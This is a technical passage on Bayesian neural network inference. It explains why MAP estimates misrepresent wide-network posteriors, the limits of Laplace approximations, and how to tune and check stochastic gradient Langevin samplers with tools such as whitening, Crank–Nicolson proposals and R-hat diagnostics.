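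Since one uses the function rather than the weights, one could look for the most probable function instead. Qiu and colleagues do this by subtracting ½ log det 𝒥 from the log posterior, where each entry of the matrix 𝒥 is the average product of the output's derivatives with respect to a pair of weights. In a regression with 200 Fourier features, maximising this objective gave functions with much higher posterior density, flatter minima and better generalisation than the MAP estimate.

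For neural networks, the same objective has trivial solutions with infinite density. This can happen in the one-example network because its 2N weights determine a single slope, so 𝒥 has rank one and its determinant is zero everywhere. Qiu and colleagues also show that the most probable function need not be closer to the posterior average than the function at the MAP estimate is. Their scalable approximation tended to improve calibration but was often only as accurate as the ordinary MAP estimate. Changing coordinates can fix a particular mode, as it does for K_1, but it is not a general substitute for averaging.

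### The Wishart distribution of a hidden kernel

With more than one example, the prior over a linear layer's kernel, given the kernel J below it, is a Wishart distribution. This is the distribution of an average of N outer products of Gaussian vectors with covariance J. Up to a constant its log density is

((N − n − 1)/2) log|K| − (N/2) Tr(J⁻¹K)

The mean is J at every width. Setting the derivative to zero gives the mode, ((N − n − 1)/N) J. (The formula printed in Aitchison's appendix lacks the 1/N, so the mode would grow with the width.)

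With 500 training examples and 501 hidden units, the mode is zero although the mean is J. For the same number of examples, the mode is 0.499 J with 1,000 units and 0.95 J with 10,000. So even the mode over kernels can be a poor summary when the width is not much larger than the number of examples.

Aitchison corrects this by adding ((n + 1)/2) log|K| to the log density, which moves the mode to exactly J. With one example, the correction adds log K_1, which is the same as taking the density over log K_1, so the corresponding row of the table comes closest to the posterior mean.

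The correction does not grow with N, so it makes no difference in a wide enough network. In *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) show that in deep Gaussian processes, a family that includes deep linear networks with the width-scaled prior, the log prior over the kernels grows in proportion to N and the log likelihood does not. As N grows, the posterior over the kernels therefore shrinks to a single point, at the kernels of the infinite-width network, and in that limit the mode over kernels summarises the kernels perfectly.

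The mode over the weights, by contrast, represents the probability around it less well as width grows. Under the prior, all weights are zero at the mode, so the hidden kernel there is zero at any width, while its prior mean is J. When the one-example network is conditioned on its target, the MAP value of K_1 falls as 1/√N. The posterior mean of K_1 stays close to 1, and its standard deviation shrinks at roughly the same rate as the MAP value. The MAP value is therefore 21 standard deviations below the mean at N = 1000 and about 69 below it at N = 10,000.

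### Does a Gaussian around the mode repair it?

The Laplace approximation is the usual way to avoid treating a single point, the MAP estimate, as the whole posterior. It is a Gaussian centred on the mode, and its covariance is the inverse Hessian of the negative log posterior there, so it is wide in directions where the log posterior is flat. Draws from this Gaussian also form a shell, which recovers some of the volume that the MAP estimate leaves out.

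The Laplace approximation is exact for a linear model with Gaussian noise, and it is usually good when the data determine all the weights well. It is also exact for the output weights of a regression network if the hidden layers are held fixed. But fixing them at the MAP estimate keeps the MAP kernel. In the one-example network at N = 1000, the output then has a prior standard deviation of √0.063 ≈ 0.25, so the target of 2 is eight standard deviations from zero.

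The Hessian over all the weights often has no usable inverse. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) lists this among the method's limitations in over-parameterised networks, where the Hessian is often not positive definite, and notes that the usual fixes can introduce bias. In the one-example network, rotating the hidden units leaves the posterior density unchanged, so at N = 1000 the Hessian is exactly zero along 999 of the 2,000 directions. A Gaussian with the corresponding covariance would have infinite variance along those directions.

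Practitioners usually replace the Hessian by the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which ignores the curvature of the network's own output and is never negative. With the prior added, every direction has positive curvature. In the one-example network, this Gaussian has the prior's variance in every direction except the one along which the output changes fastest. One can then draw weights from it or use it with a linearised network:

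- If one draws weights and runs the actual network, the hidden kernel is nearly right. K_1 averages 1.063, where the exact posterior mean is 1.003. But the outputs have a standard deviation of about 1 around the target, even though the noise is zero and every true posterior draw fits the target exactly. The error comes from products of changes in the two layers, and it stays about the same size at any width.
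- If one replaces the network by its linear approximation at the mode, the output fits the target. The derivatives, however, now come from the MAP weights, which are too small. Add a second input that is zero in the training example, and rescale so that K_0 is still 1. For a new example that uses only the second input, the linearised network predicts a standard deviation of 0.25. The correct value is 1.00.

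The first of these failures is well known in practice. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes severe underfitting with the Laplace approximation. It presents linearisation as the consistent choice, because using the Gauss–Newton matrix already amounts to linearising the network. That argument justifies using the same linear network for the covariance and the predictions, but it does not show that the mode is a good place to linearise.

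MacKay gives an example in which both the centre and the error bars of a Gaussian fitted at the mode are badly wrong. Four widgets have measured values of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, with a noise standard deviation of 1. Their true values have a Gaussian prior of unknown variance. He averages over this variance, finds the mode and fits a Gaussian there. This gives sensible estimates of 2.8, −2.8, 2.4 and −2.4, each with an error bar of 0.9. He then adds four unmeasured widgets, which should not affect the estimates for the first four. Those estimates shrink to between 0.035 and 0.040 in magnitude, with error bars of only 0.11. Widening a network similarly adds many parameters that the data barely determine.

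Choosing the prior variance is another difficulty. Many users of the Laplace approximation choose it after training by maximising an approximate evidence. Pal and Rai show that for ReLU networks the result depends on how each hidden unit's scale is divided between its incoming and outgoing weights. Their smallest example is the single-unit network c·ReLU(ax). If a = c = 1 and the sum of squared inputs is 100 times the noise variance, their formula gives a prior precision (the inverse of the variance) of 0.50. With a = 10 and c = 0.1 the function is the same, but the precision is 0.010. They propose rescaling every hidden unit to a standard balance between its incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the Gaussian. Networks that differ only in this scaling then get the same precision, but the Gaussian still approximates the posterior only near the mode.

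Many published Laplace approximations are not centred on a MAP estimate. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) uses pretrained weights instead, calls this a common approximation, and describes the result as a pragmatic, local estimate around one trained solution. That description seems fair for a wide network.

### Checks to run on a trained network

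The cheapest check compares squared weight norms with their prior expectation. Under the width-scaled prior, a layer with N_(ℓ−1) inputs and N_ℓ units has an expected squared norm of N_ℓ. So compute

ρ_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖² / N_ℓ

Under the prior, this ratio has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/(N_(ℓ−1) N_ℓ)). For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 units, the standard deviation is 0.003, so even a ratio of 0.9 is far outside the range typical under the prior.

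A posterior draw could in principle also fall outside that range, since the data change the weights. Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, explain why this should not happen in the hidden layers of a very wide regression network. They transform only the output weights, by subtracting the posterior mean given the hidden layers and whitening with the posterior covariance. With the number of examples fixed, the divergence between the prior and the transformed posterior goes to zero as the hidden layers widen. This result covers all the weights jointly, unlike the earlier one about single weights. Because the hidden weights are not transformed, their squared norms should look like those of prior draws in a wide enough network. When the number of examples is comparable to the width, a moderate departure from 1 does not by itself indicate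 a problem.

For a linear or ReLU network without biases, the best measure is the product of all the layers' ratios, because moving scale from one layer to another changes the individual ratios but not their product. At N = 1000, the MAP estimate of the one-example network has ratios of 0.063 and 0.063. Plain weight decay with the equivalent single coefficient gives 0.002 and 2, and the 2 might look reassuring on its own. The product is 0.004 in both cases, whereas for typical posterior draws it is close to 1.

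A low product is good evidence that the weights are unrepresentative of the posterior under the stated prior. A product near 1 is much weaker evidence that they are representative, because a freshly initialised network also has a product near 1, and a network trained briefly without weight decay may have kept its initial norms.

The hidden kernels allow a similar comparison, which is often easier to interpret in a nonlinear network. It compares the average diagonal entry of the trained network's K_ℓ with the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity across a few hundred networks drawn from the prior, using the same inputs. In a linear network's first hidden layer with a single example, the prior standard deviation is √(2/N) times the mean, so the comparison becomes stricter as the network widens. If the trained value is far outside the prior's range, the next step is to find out whether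 the difference comes from the data or from using the mode.

To help separate these explanations, one can train MAP estimates at widths N and 4N with the width-scaled penalty and compare their kernels with the prior kernel. In a linear network with one hidden layer, low noise and fixed data, the missing volume term halves the ratio of the MAP kernel to the prior kernel when the width goes from N to 4N. The posterior mean kernel would instead move towards the prior kernel. A ratio that keeps falling as the network widens is therefore a property of the mode, not something the network learned from the data.

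One way to test a Laplace approximation is to draw weights from it and compute the training error with the actual network. An error far above the noise level means that the Gaussian extends into regions where the posterior has almost no probability. Where feasible, it also helps to recompute the quantity of interest in different coordinates, for instance by finding the mode over a small kernel. If the answer changes by more than its error bar, the error bar is too small.

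Samples from a Gaussian posterior over d weights typically have a log density about d/2 below the mode. For a network with a million weights, the samples' log density should therefore be about 500,000 below that of the MAP estimate. This gap does not mean that the sampler has failed to find good solutions. Running an optimiser from each sample would close the gap, but only by replacing the samples with modes.

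## Running Langevin sampling on the weights

Whether Langevin samples come from the posterior depends on the step size, the minibatch noise and the coordinates used for the weights.

### The Langevin equation and its discrete update

Write π(θ) for the posterior density. The Langevin equation moves a point through weight space in continuous time:

dθ = ½ ∇log π(θ) dt + dW

The first term pushes the point towards higher density. The second is Brownian motion, which adds independent Gaussian noise of variance dt to each weight over a short time dt.

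Suppose many such points start in different places, and let p be the density of their positions. It changes according to the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂p/∂t = −½ ∇·(p ∇log π − ∇p)

The first term in the bracket is the flow of points up the gradient, and the second is their spread from crowded regions into emptier ones. If p = π, then p ∇log π equals ∇p, so the two flows cancel everywhere and the density stops changing. The posterior is therefore a stationary distribution. Under mild conditions it is the only one, and a single long path spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

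A computer has to hold the gradient constant over a short time ε, which gives the update

θ ← θ + (ε/2) ∇log π(θ) + √ε ξ

where ξ is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, use this convention. Many later papers define the step size as ε/2, so their values need doubling before a comparison.

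Without the noise term √ε ξ, the sampler becomes MAP optimisation by gradient ascent on the log posterior with learning rate ε/2. A program with noise of the wrong size will still run and reduce the loss, so the noise size is worth checking carefully.

The usual mistake is to forget to rescale the noise when the loss is averaged. If the training code minimises the negative log posterior divided by the number of examples n, with learning rate η, the matching step size is ε = 2η/n and the noise needs a standard deviation of √(2η/n). With η = 0.1 and n = 50,000, this is 0.002. Leaving out the n gives a standard deviation of √(2η) = 0.45, and the sampler then runs at a temperature of 50,000 instead of 1.

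The whole procedure is then:

1. Write the network in the NTK parameterisation, so that every weight has a standard Gaussian prior.
2. Start from a draw from the prior or from a trained network.
3. Compute the gradient of the log posterior, move by ε/2 times the gradient, and add √ε ξ.
4. Repeat, and discard the early part of the run, in which the chain still depends on its starting point.
5. Store a weight setting at regular intervals, since neighbouring ones are almost identical.

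### Minibatches and decreasing steps

The exact gradient takes a pass over all n training examples at every step. SGLD estimates it from a random minibatch of b examples:

∇log p(θ) + (n/b) Σ_{i in batch} ∇log p(y_i | x_i, θ)

The factor n/b makes the estimate correct on average. Without it, the sampler would weight the likelihood as if there were only b examples. The prior's gradient is not multiplied by this factor because the prior enters the posterior once, not once per example.

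The estimate adds noise of its own. If V is the variance of one component of the estimated gradient, each step carries gradient noise of variance ε²V/4 on top of the injected variance ε. The ratio of the two is εV/4, which vanishes as ε goes to zero, as does the error from holding the gradient constant. Welling and Teh therefore let the step size shrink over the run, subject to two conditions:

Σ ε_t = ∞ and Σ ε_t² < ∞

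The step sizes ε_t should have an infinite sum, so that the chain can travel as far as it needs to from any starting point. Their squares should have a finite sum, a condition taken from stochastic optimisation, where it stops the weights from bouncing around the mode for ever. A typical schedule is ε_t = a(c + t)^(−γ) with 0.5 < γ ≤ 1. Averages over the run should weight each draw by its step size, because smaller steps give less new information per draw.

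The second condition, that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, is stricter than necessary for sampling. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) gives t^(−1/3) as the best rate of decay for the step size, which violates this condition. Even at this rate, the error of an average over K steps falls only as K^(−1/3), compared with K^(−1/2) for independent draws.

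Practitioners mostly keep the step constant, because a chain with shrinking steps slows down the longer it runs. In a two-parameter experiment, Welling and Teh reduced the step from 0.01 to 0.0001, so by the end each step covered a hundredth of the original time. They suggested freezing the step size once it is small enough. Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, show that this loses little. For a constant step they bound the mean squared error of an average over K steps by a constant times

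ε² + 1/(Kε)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the random error of a finite run. The best step size is proportional to K^(−1/3), and the error then falls as K^(−1/3), as it does under the best decreasing schedule. Halving the error requires eight times as many steps, each half as large.

### How large the error is on a Gaussian

For a standard Gaussian target the gradient of the log density is −θ, and the update for one coordinate becomes

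θ ← (1 − ε/2) θ + √ε ξ

In the long run the variance v must satisfy v = (1 − ε/2)² v + ε, so

v = 1/(1 − ε/4)

Gradient noise of variance V adds ε²V/4 to the right-hand side of the equation for v, and the result becomes

v = (1 + εV/4) / (1 − ε/4)

The correct value is 1. The mean is right at any step size below 4, beyond which the chain diverges. Smaller steps reduce the error in the variance, but the chain then takes about 2/ε steps to forget its position:

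| Step size ε | Variance, V = 0 | Variance, V = 100 | Steps to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1.003 | 1.25 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 1.0003 | 1.03 | 2,000 |

With exact gradients, a step of 0.1 is accurate enough for most purposes. With V = 100, the step must be a hundred times smaller to be as accurate.

One can measure the gradient noise in a real network by computing the covariance of the per-example gradients within a minibatch. Welling and Teh multiply it by n²/b to get the covariance of the whole gradient estimate, take the largest eigenvalue, and require ε/4 times that eigenvalue to be far below 1. This product is the ratio εV/4 in the noisiest direction. They concede that SGLD "is not a silver bullet" and calculate that, at such a step size, crossing the posterior takes on the order of n/b steps, the number in one full pass over the data.

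### Why SGLD can turn into SGD on large data sets

A constant learning rate η on the averaged loss means that ε shrinks as 1/n. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018) proves that SGLD does not stay accurate on large data sets in this setting, even though the steps get smaller. The injected variance ε falls as 1/n, but the variance of the gradient noise, ε²V/4, does not fall, because V grows as n²/b. For large n the injected noise becomes negligible, and SGLD behaves like stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is the same algorithm without injected noise.

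A simple case is estimating the mean of n observations that have unit variance, under a very broad prior. The posterior variance is 1/n. With ε = 2η/n, the formula for a Gaussian target, rescaled to this posterior, gives a long-run variance of

(1/n) × (1 + ηn/(2b)) / (1 − η/2)

With η = 0.1, minibatches of 100 and n = 50,000, the variance of the Langevin samples is 27.4 times the posterior variance. Plain SGD gives 26.3 times, so the injected noise, which is supposed to produce the posterior, accounts for about 4% of the variance. With 500,000 observations, the factor for Langevin sampling rises to 264. With exact gradients, it is 1.05 for any n.

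Brosse and colleagues ran a two-parameter logistic regression on 100 to 100,000 simulated examples. With exact gradients, the distance between the average draw and the mode fell at the correct rate of 1/n, but for SGLD and SGD it levelled off. On a larger real data set, SGLD and SGD had very similar test likelihoods when n was large. The paper's proofs require a log posterior that has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere, which excludes neural networks. But the comparison of ε with ε²V/4 does not depend on that assumption, so the warning still applies to networks even if the exact formulas do not.

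The simplest remedy is a smaller step size ε or a larger minibatch size b. If ε is proportional to n^(−β) and b to n^α, Brosse and colleagues recommend α + β = 2. For example, one can keep b constant and make ε proportional to 1/n², or make b a constant fraction of the data and ε proportional to 1/n. In both cases the total computation grows in proportion to n, up to logarithmic factors.

### Reducing the error without shrinking the step

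A control variate reduces gradient noise by comparing each example's gradient with its value at a fixed reference point θ₀. The sampler computes the full gradient at θ₀ once, then uses a minibatch at each step to estimate only how much the gradient has changed from its value there. When the task is to estimate a mean, this change is the same for every example, so the noise disappears completely. Brosse and colleagues use the mode as θ₀ and show that the resulting sampler comes as close to the posterior as one with exact gradients, with an amount of computation per step that does not depend on n.

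In a wide network the MAP estimate is a poor reference point, because almost no draws come near it. In the one-example network at N = 1000, the derivatives of the output with respect to the output weights are about four times as large at a typical draw as at the MAP estimate, so subtracting one gradient from the other cancels little. Some variants update the reference point during the run, but Brosse and colleagues note that these variants have detailed guarantees only for single-peaked posteriors of the kind their own proofs cover.

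Vollmer and colleagues instead inject less noise, so that the injected noise and the gradient noise add up to the right amount. In one dimension, this means multiplying √ε ξ by 1 − εV/8. The general formula in their introduction has ε/2 in place of ε/8, which overcorrects, but their worked Gaussian example is right. For ε = 0.1 and V = 10, the correction lowers the variance from 1.28 to 1.04. For V = 100, the correction fails because the gradient noise alone is two and a half times the total the step should have.

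#### Metropolis correction

A Metropolis correction removes the error of the discrete steps entirely. It treats the Langevin update as a proposal θ′ and accepts it with probability

min{1, π(θ′) q(θ | θ′) / (π(θ) q(θ′ | θ))}

where q(θ′ | θ) is the Gaussian density of proposing θ′ from θ. After a rejection the chain stays where it is for that step. The ratio requires the log posterior on the whole data set, so the correction gives up the savings from minibatches.

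The acceptance test also rejects more proposals as the dimension grows. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the average acceptance rate is close to 2Φ(−√(dε³)/8), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. With ε = 0.1, the rate is 90% for a thousand weights but about one in 13,000 for a million. Without the test, each weight's variance would be 3% too large in both cases. The test adds up this small mismatch over all the weights, so ε has to fall as d^(−1/3) to keep the acceptance rate constant.

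Hron and colleagues leave out the correction in their experiments on wide networks but still compute the acceptance probability, and they tune the sampler to keep the average probability above 98%. This is a useful way to choose ε when computing full gradients is feasible, but it is strict. On a standard Gaussian with a million weights, plain Langevin steps would need ε ≈ 0.003 to meet this threshold. In single-precision arithmetic, rounding alone changed the acceptance probabilities in their experiments by two to five percentage points, so small differences in these probabilities mean little.

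#### Symmetric splitting

Other methods arrange the steps so that their errors cancel. *Ergodicity and error estimate of laws* (2025) alternates between following the gradient and adding noise, and chooses the order of the two at random each time. The random order is meant to reduce the error from order ε to order ε². On a standard Gaussian, which has variance 1, with the gradient part solved exactly and ε = 0.1, always adding the noise last gives a variance of 1.051, and always adding it first gives 0.951. Choosing the order at random gives 1.0008.

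*Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (2024) divides the data at random into minibatches and runs through them in order, then in reverse. Every example contributes equally over the double pass, and the sequence of steps is the same forwards and backwards, which improves the accuracy of averages. The method uses Langevin sampling with momentum, and each step needs only one minibatch.

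#### Preconditioning and adaptive steps

Preconditioning gives different weights different step sizes. Welling and Teh multiply the gradient by a matrix M and draw the noise with covariance εM. If M is constant, the underlying continuous process still has the posterior as its stationary distribution. Many samplers instead adapt M to recent gradients, as popular optimisers do, so M depends on θ and the update needs an extra term containing the derivatives of M.

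Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that several well-known methods omit this term because it is expensive, and so sample from the wrong distribution. In one dimension, the result is the posterior divided by M(θ), because the chain lingers where its steps are small. (Rajpal and colleagues print the reciprocal of this factor.)

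Their own method uses one step size for all the weights and shrinks it where recent gradients are large. Because the sampler lingers where its steps are small, they weight each draw by its step size, and they prove that the weighted averages have a bias of order ε. They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, using a three-layer network and minibatches of 100. With a Gaussian prior, accuracy was about the same as for ordinary SGLD (95.25% against 95.23%). With a horseshoe prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, accuracy rose from 98.03% to 98.12% and the negative log likelihood fell from 0.086 to 0.080. The adaptive version also remained stable at step sizes at which SGLD diverged. However, their formula for the network's predictions weights all draws equally, and the theorem does not cover that average. These results give little reason to adapt the step size for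 the width-scaled Gaussian prior.

### What the recent bounds guarantee

*Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin and Whalley, 2026) bounds the Wasserstein distance between the posterior and the long-run distribution of constant-step SGLD. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It is at most of order ε if the fourth power of the gradient error has a finite average, and at most of order √ε if only the error's variance is finite.

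They show with an example that the variance of the gradient error is not enough to determine the shape of SGLD's long-run distribution. The error is zero except with a small probability p, when it jumps to ±s/√p. Its variance is s² for every p, so on a standard Gaussian target SGLD's long-run variance always follows the formula given earlier, but the shape of the distribution can be quite wrong. With p = 10⁻⁸, the distance falls in proportion to √ε at moderate step sizes and in proportion to ε only at much smaller ones. In a real data set, a few mislabelled examples with enormous gradients might have a similar effect, which checking only the variance would not reveal.

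Researchers disagree about whether minibatches save computation at a given accuracy. Brosse and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which plain SGLD takes no less computation than full gradients. Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026) revisit one of these analyses in *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. They trace its conclusion that minibatch size does not affect the amount of computation to bounds that were too loose. According to their analysis, full gradients take less computation only when the data set and the minibatch are both small. This happens when n is below 1/δ and the minibatch contains less than a fraction 1 − δn of the data, where δ is the acceptable root-mean-square error.

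Suppose n = 50,000 and the target error δ is a tenth of the posterior standard deviation, which is of order 1/√n. Then δ is about 0.00045 and 1/δ is about 2,200, well below n. For small minibatches, Majka and colleagues' formulas imply that SGLD takes less computation by a factor of δn, or about 22, ignoring constants. This is compatible with the failure that Brosse and colleagues found, since Majka and colleagues choose the step size to meet the accuracy target rather than fixing it at a multiple of 1/n.

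Both 2026 analyses assume a posterior with a single peak and a minimum curvature everywhere. A network's weight posterior does not have this shape, because swapping hidden units produces equally high peaks elsewhere. The bounds are a good guide to how the error changes with ε, n and b, but they do not guarantee the accuracy of any particular run on a network.

### Choosing the coordinates

A single step size must be small enough for the narrowest direction of the posterior, while the widest direction determines how long the chain takes to explore it. The scales of these directions can differ greatly under the width-scaled prior. In the one-example network at N = 1000, the prior standard deviation is 1 for a hidden weight and 0.03 for an output weight.

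Whitened coordinates divide each weight by its prior standard deviation, so every prior becomes a standard Gaussian. The NTK parameterisation does this automatically, and sampling in these coordinates is equivalent to preconditioning with the prior covariance. In the one-example network with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, the largest stable step is about 0.00004 in the original coordinates and about 0.02 in whitened ones, 500 times larger. At these step sizes, a hidden weight takes roughly 50,000 steps to decorrelate from its starting position in the original coordinates and roughly 100 in whitened ones.

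The data still leave one narrow direction, along which the output changes fastest, and its variance is about 1/200 of the prior's. With n examples there can be n such directions. The transformation of the output weights by Hron and colleagues, which makes the posterior approach the prior as the network widens, removes the narrowness they cause. Let Ψ be the n by N matrix of last-layer activations divided by √N. At each step the sampler computes an upper triangular matrix U from the Cholesky decomposition

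UᵀU = σ²I + ΨᵀΨ

and obtains the whitened output weights from the new coordinates φ by

θ_out = U⁻¹ [ (Uᵀ)⁻¹ Ψᵀ y + σφ ]

The sampler follows the gradient of the new coordinates' log density, which includes the log determinant of this map, N log σ − Σ log U_ii. When a hidden weight changes, the formula adjusts the output weights to keep the network fitting the data, so the chain no longer has to move slowly along a narrow ridge.

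In the new coordinates, φ is exactly standard Gaussian at any width. The data enter the posterior only through the likelihood averaged over the output weights, and this average depends on the hidden weights only through the hidden kernel.

In the one-example network, shifting K_1 by one prior standard deviation changes this averaged likelihood by roughly a factor of two at N = 10 but by only 7% at N = 1000. The target therefore becomes easier to sample as the network widens.

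Hron and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using the class labels as regression targets. They counted effective samples, the number of independent draws that would give equally precise averages. With three hidden layers of 1,024 units and 256 training examples, the transformation produced up to 50 times as many effective samples per step. It still produced about ten times as many with up to 40,960 examples, far outside the regime the theory covers. For a residual network, a deeper convolutional design, the gain was at least tenfold with about 1,000 examples but disappeared with about 10,000. They suggest that the data set was too large for the network's width, or that neither chain had come close to its stationary distribution after three million steps.

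The transformation added at most 50% to the time per step in the cases they highlight, although the computation needed for the decomposition grows as N³. For very wide networks, they give an alternative that grows as n³. A bigger restriction is that the exact method cannot use minibatches. It needs a full pass over the data at each step because Ψ contains the activations for every training example.

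### Samplers that improve with width

Even when the target is exactly a standard Gaussian, a Langevin proposal does not quite preserve it, and with a million weights this small mismatch is enough to make a Metropolis test reject almost everything. The Crank–Nicolson proposal removes the mismatch:

φ′ = √(1 − β²) φ + βξ

If φ is standard Gaussian, so is φ′, for any β between 0 and 1 and in any dimension. A Langevin step with ε = 0.1 shrinks φ by a factor of 0.95 and adds noise of size 0.316. The Crank–Nicolson proposal with the same shrinkage adds noise of size 0.312. This reduction of about 1% in the noise raises the acceptance rate on a million-dimensional Gaussian from one in 13,000 to 100%.

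Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti (2025), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, apply this proposal in the coordinates of Hron and colleagues. They prove that, for any fixed β, the acceptance probability tends to 1 as the width grows, both for this proposal and for a version that adds the gradient of the log likelihood to it. They also describe a variant that samples only the hidden weights and then draws the output weights exactly from their Gaussian distribution.

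The experiments used one hidden layer of 512 to 8,192 units, 256 CIFAR-10 images and a million steps per run. As width increased, the acceptance rates of both Crank–Nicolson samplers rose, while the rate for Langevin sampling with momentum generally fell. For β = 0.1 and 0.2, the number of effective samples per step followed the same pattern. In the widest networks, the Crank–Nicolson sampler without gradients did about as well as the one with them, and each of its steps takes less computation. In narrower networks it did much worse, because it proposes moves without using the data.

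Hron and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each width, whereas Pezzetti and colleagues gave all the samplers the same noise coefficient. Their comparison therefore shows that Crank–Nicolson proposals need no retuning as the network widens, but it probably understates how well a tuned Langevin sampler performs. All the networks they compared were also wider than the number of training examples. With tens of thousands of examples and layers of a few hundred units, the transformed posterior is no longer close to a Gaussian, and SGLD in whitened coordinates with a small step is often the only one of these methods that is computationally feasible.

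## Checking that the chain has reached the posterior

Even with the right step size and noise, a Langevin chain needs time to reach the region that holds most of the posterior probability. If it starts at the MAP estimate and stops too early, its draws all lie near the mode and their spread is too small.

### A chain started at the MAP estimate

We can calculate how long this takes in the one-example network with N = 1000, whitened coordinates, noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01 and step size ε = 0.0001. Each squared weight drifts towards its prior mean at a rate of about ε per step, so K_1 moves just under two thirds of the way to its posterior mean in 1/ε = 10,000 steps. The table gives averages over many such chains. Its last column is for a new example that uses only a second input, which was zero in the training example.

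| Steps from the MAP estimate | K_1 | Standard deviation of the new prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 50,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exact posterior | 1.003 | 1.00 |

After 1,000 steps the predictions are about eight times too confident. A plot of the training loss would show nothing wrong, because the network fits the target throughout.

### R-hat and effective sample size

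The usual check is to run several chains and compare them. Take M chains of S draws each, and any quantity computed from the weights. Let V_w be the average variance of that quantity within a chain, and V_b the variance of the M chain means. Then

R̂ = √( (S − 1)/S + V_b/V_w )

R-hat is far above 1 if the chains are still in separate regions, and close to 1 if their means agree. *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* (2023) uses it to find a lower bound on the time a sampler needs, since a value near 1 is necessary for convergence but does not prove it. The paper's formula includes a small correction for the number of chains and omits the square root used in other definitions. A value of 1.2 without the root is about 1.1 with it, so a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

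The chains must start in different places. If four chains all start at the MAP estimate of the one-example network and run for 1,000 steps, their values of K_1 rise together from 0.063 to 0.16. R-hat for K_1 is then typically about 1.005, even though every chain is still far from the posterior mean of K_1, which is 1.003. Cutting each chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains raises R-hat to about 2, because the halves have different means. Splitting the chains and also starting some of them from prior draws is safer.

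*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) shows that the classic R-hat also misses failures when a chain has heavy tails or the chains have different variances. Two chains with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 have an R-hat of about 1, even though one of them may be stuck. Vehtari and colleagues instead compute R-hat on the ranks of the values among all the draws, and do the same for distances from the median, which exposes unequal spreads. They also suggest plotting the ranks for each chain instead of traces.

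Thresholds for R-hat have become stricter. Pezzetti and colleagues accept a value below 1.2 for their wide networks. With the Crank–Nicolson sampler, R-hat moved closer to 1 as the width of these networks grew. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, require an R-hat below 1.01 across four chains and an effective sample size above 400.

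For S draws, the effective sample size is

S / (1 + 2 Σ_k ρ_k)

where ρ_k is the correlation between draws k steps apart. With 400 effective samples, the error of a posterior mean is about 5% of the posterior standard deviation. For one coordinate of a standard Gaussian, S Langevin steps give about Sε/4 effective samples. At ε = 0.001, reaching 400 takes 1.6 million steps. Like R-hat, the effective sample size differs from one quantity to another, and it can be large for a chain that has explored only one of several modes.

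### Why single weights are the wrong thing to compare

Hidden units can be swapped freely, so a layer of N units gives N! copies of every solution, or about 3.6 million for ten units. Two chains around different copies will have different means for almost every weight, so R-hat on the weights will be large however long they run. Predictions and hidden kernels are the same for all copies, so R-hat is informative when computed on them.

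Izmailov and colleagues measured both kinds of R-hat in their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 images and 98% on film reviews had an R-hat below 1.1. Most weights also had a small R-hat, but enough had very large values to show that the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes computing R-hat separately for each held-out prediction, or for one performance measure over the whole test set. Computing it for each prediction is safer, because two chains can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Training examples are less useful than held-out ones, because every chain that fits the training data will agree on them.

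Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studied these symmetries in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The data came from a network with 5 hidden units, and the fitted networks had 5 to 40. Each chain started at its own MAP solution and then ran SGLD or the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The chains reordered their units less than once per run on average. When the fitted networks had 5 units, the variance of the weights across all chains stayed constant as the amount of data grew, while the variance around a single ordering of the units vanished.

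Rügamer also gives a theorem that a single chain almost surely never leaves its ordering. The theorem assumes that reordering the units before an update has exactly the same effect as reordering them afterwards. Langevin updates add separate random noise to each unit, so this assumption holds only on average, and in the long run a true Langevin chain can visit every ordering. The rarity of swaps in these runs is therefore an empirical finding about networks with at most 40 units.

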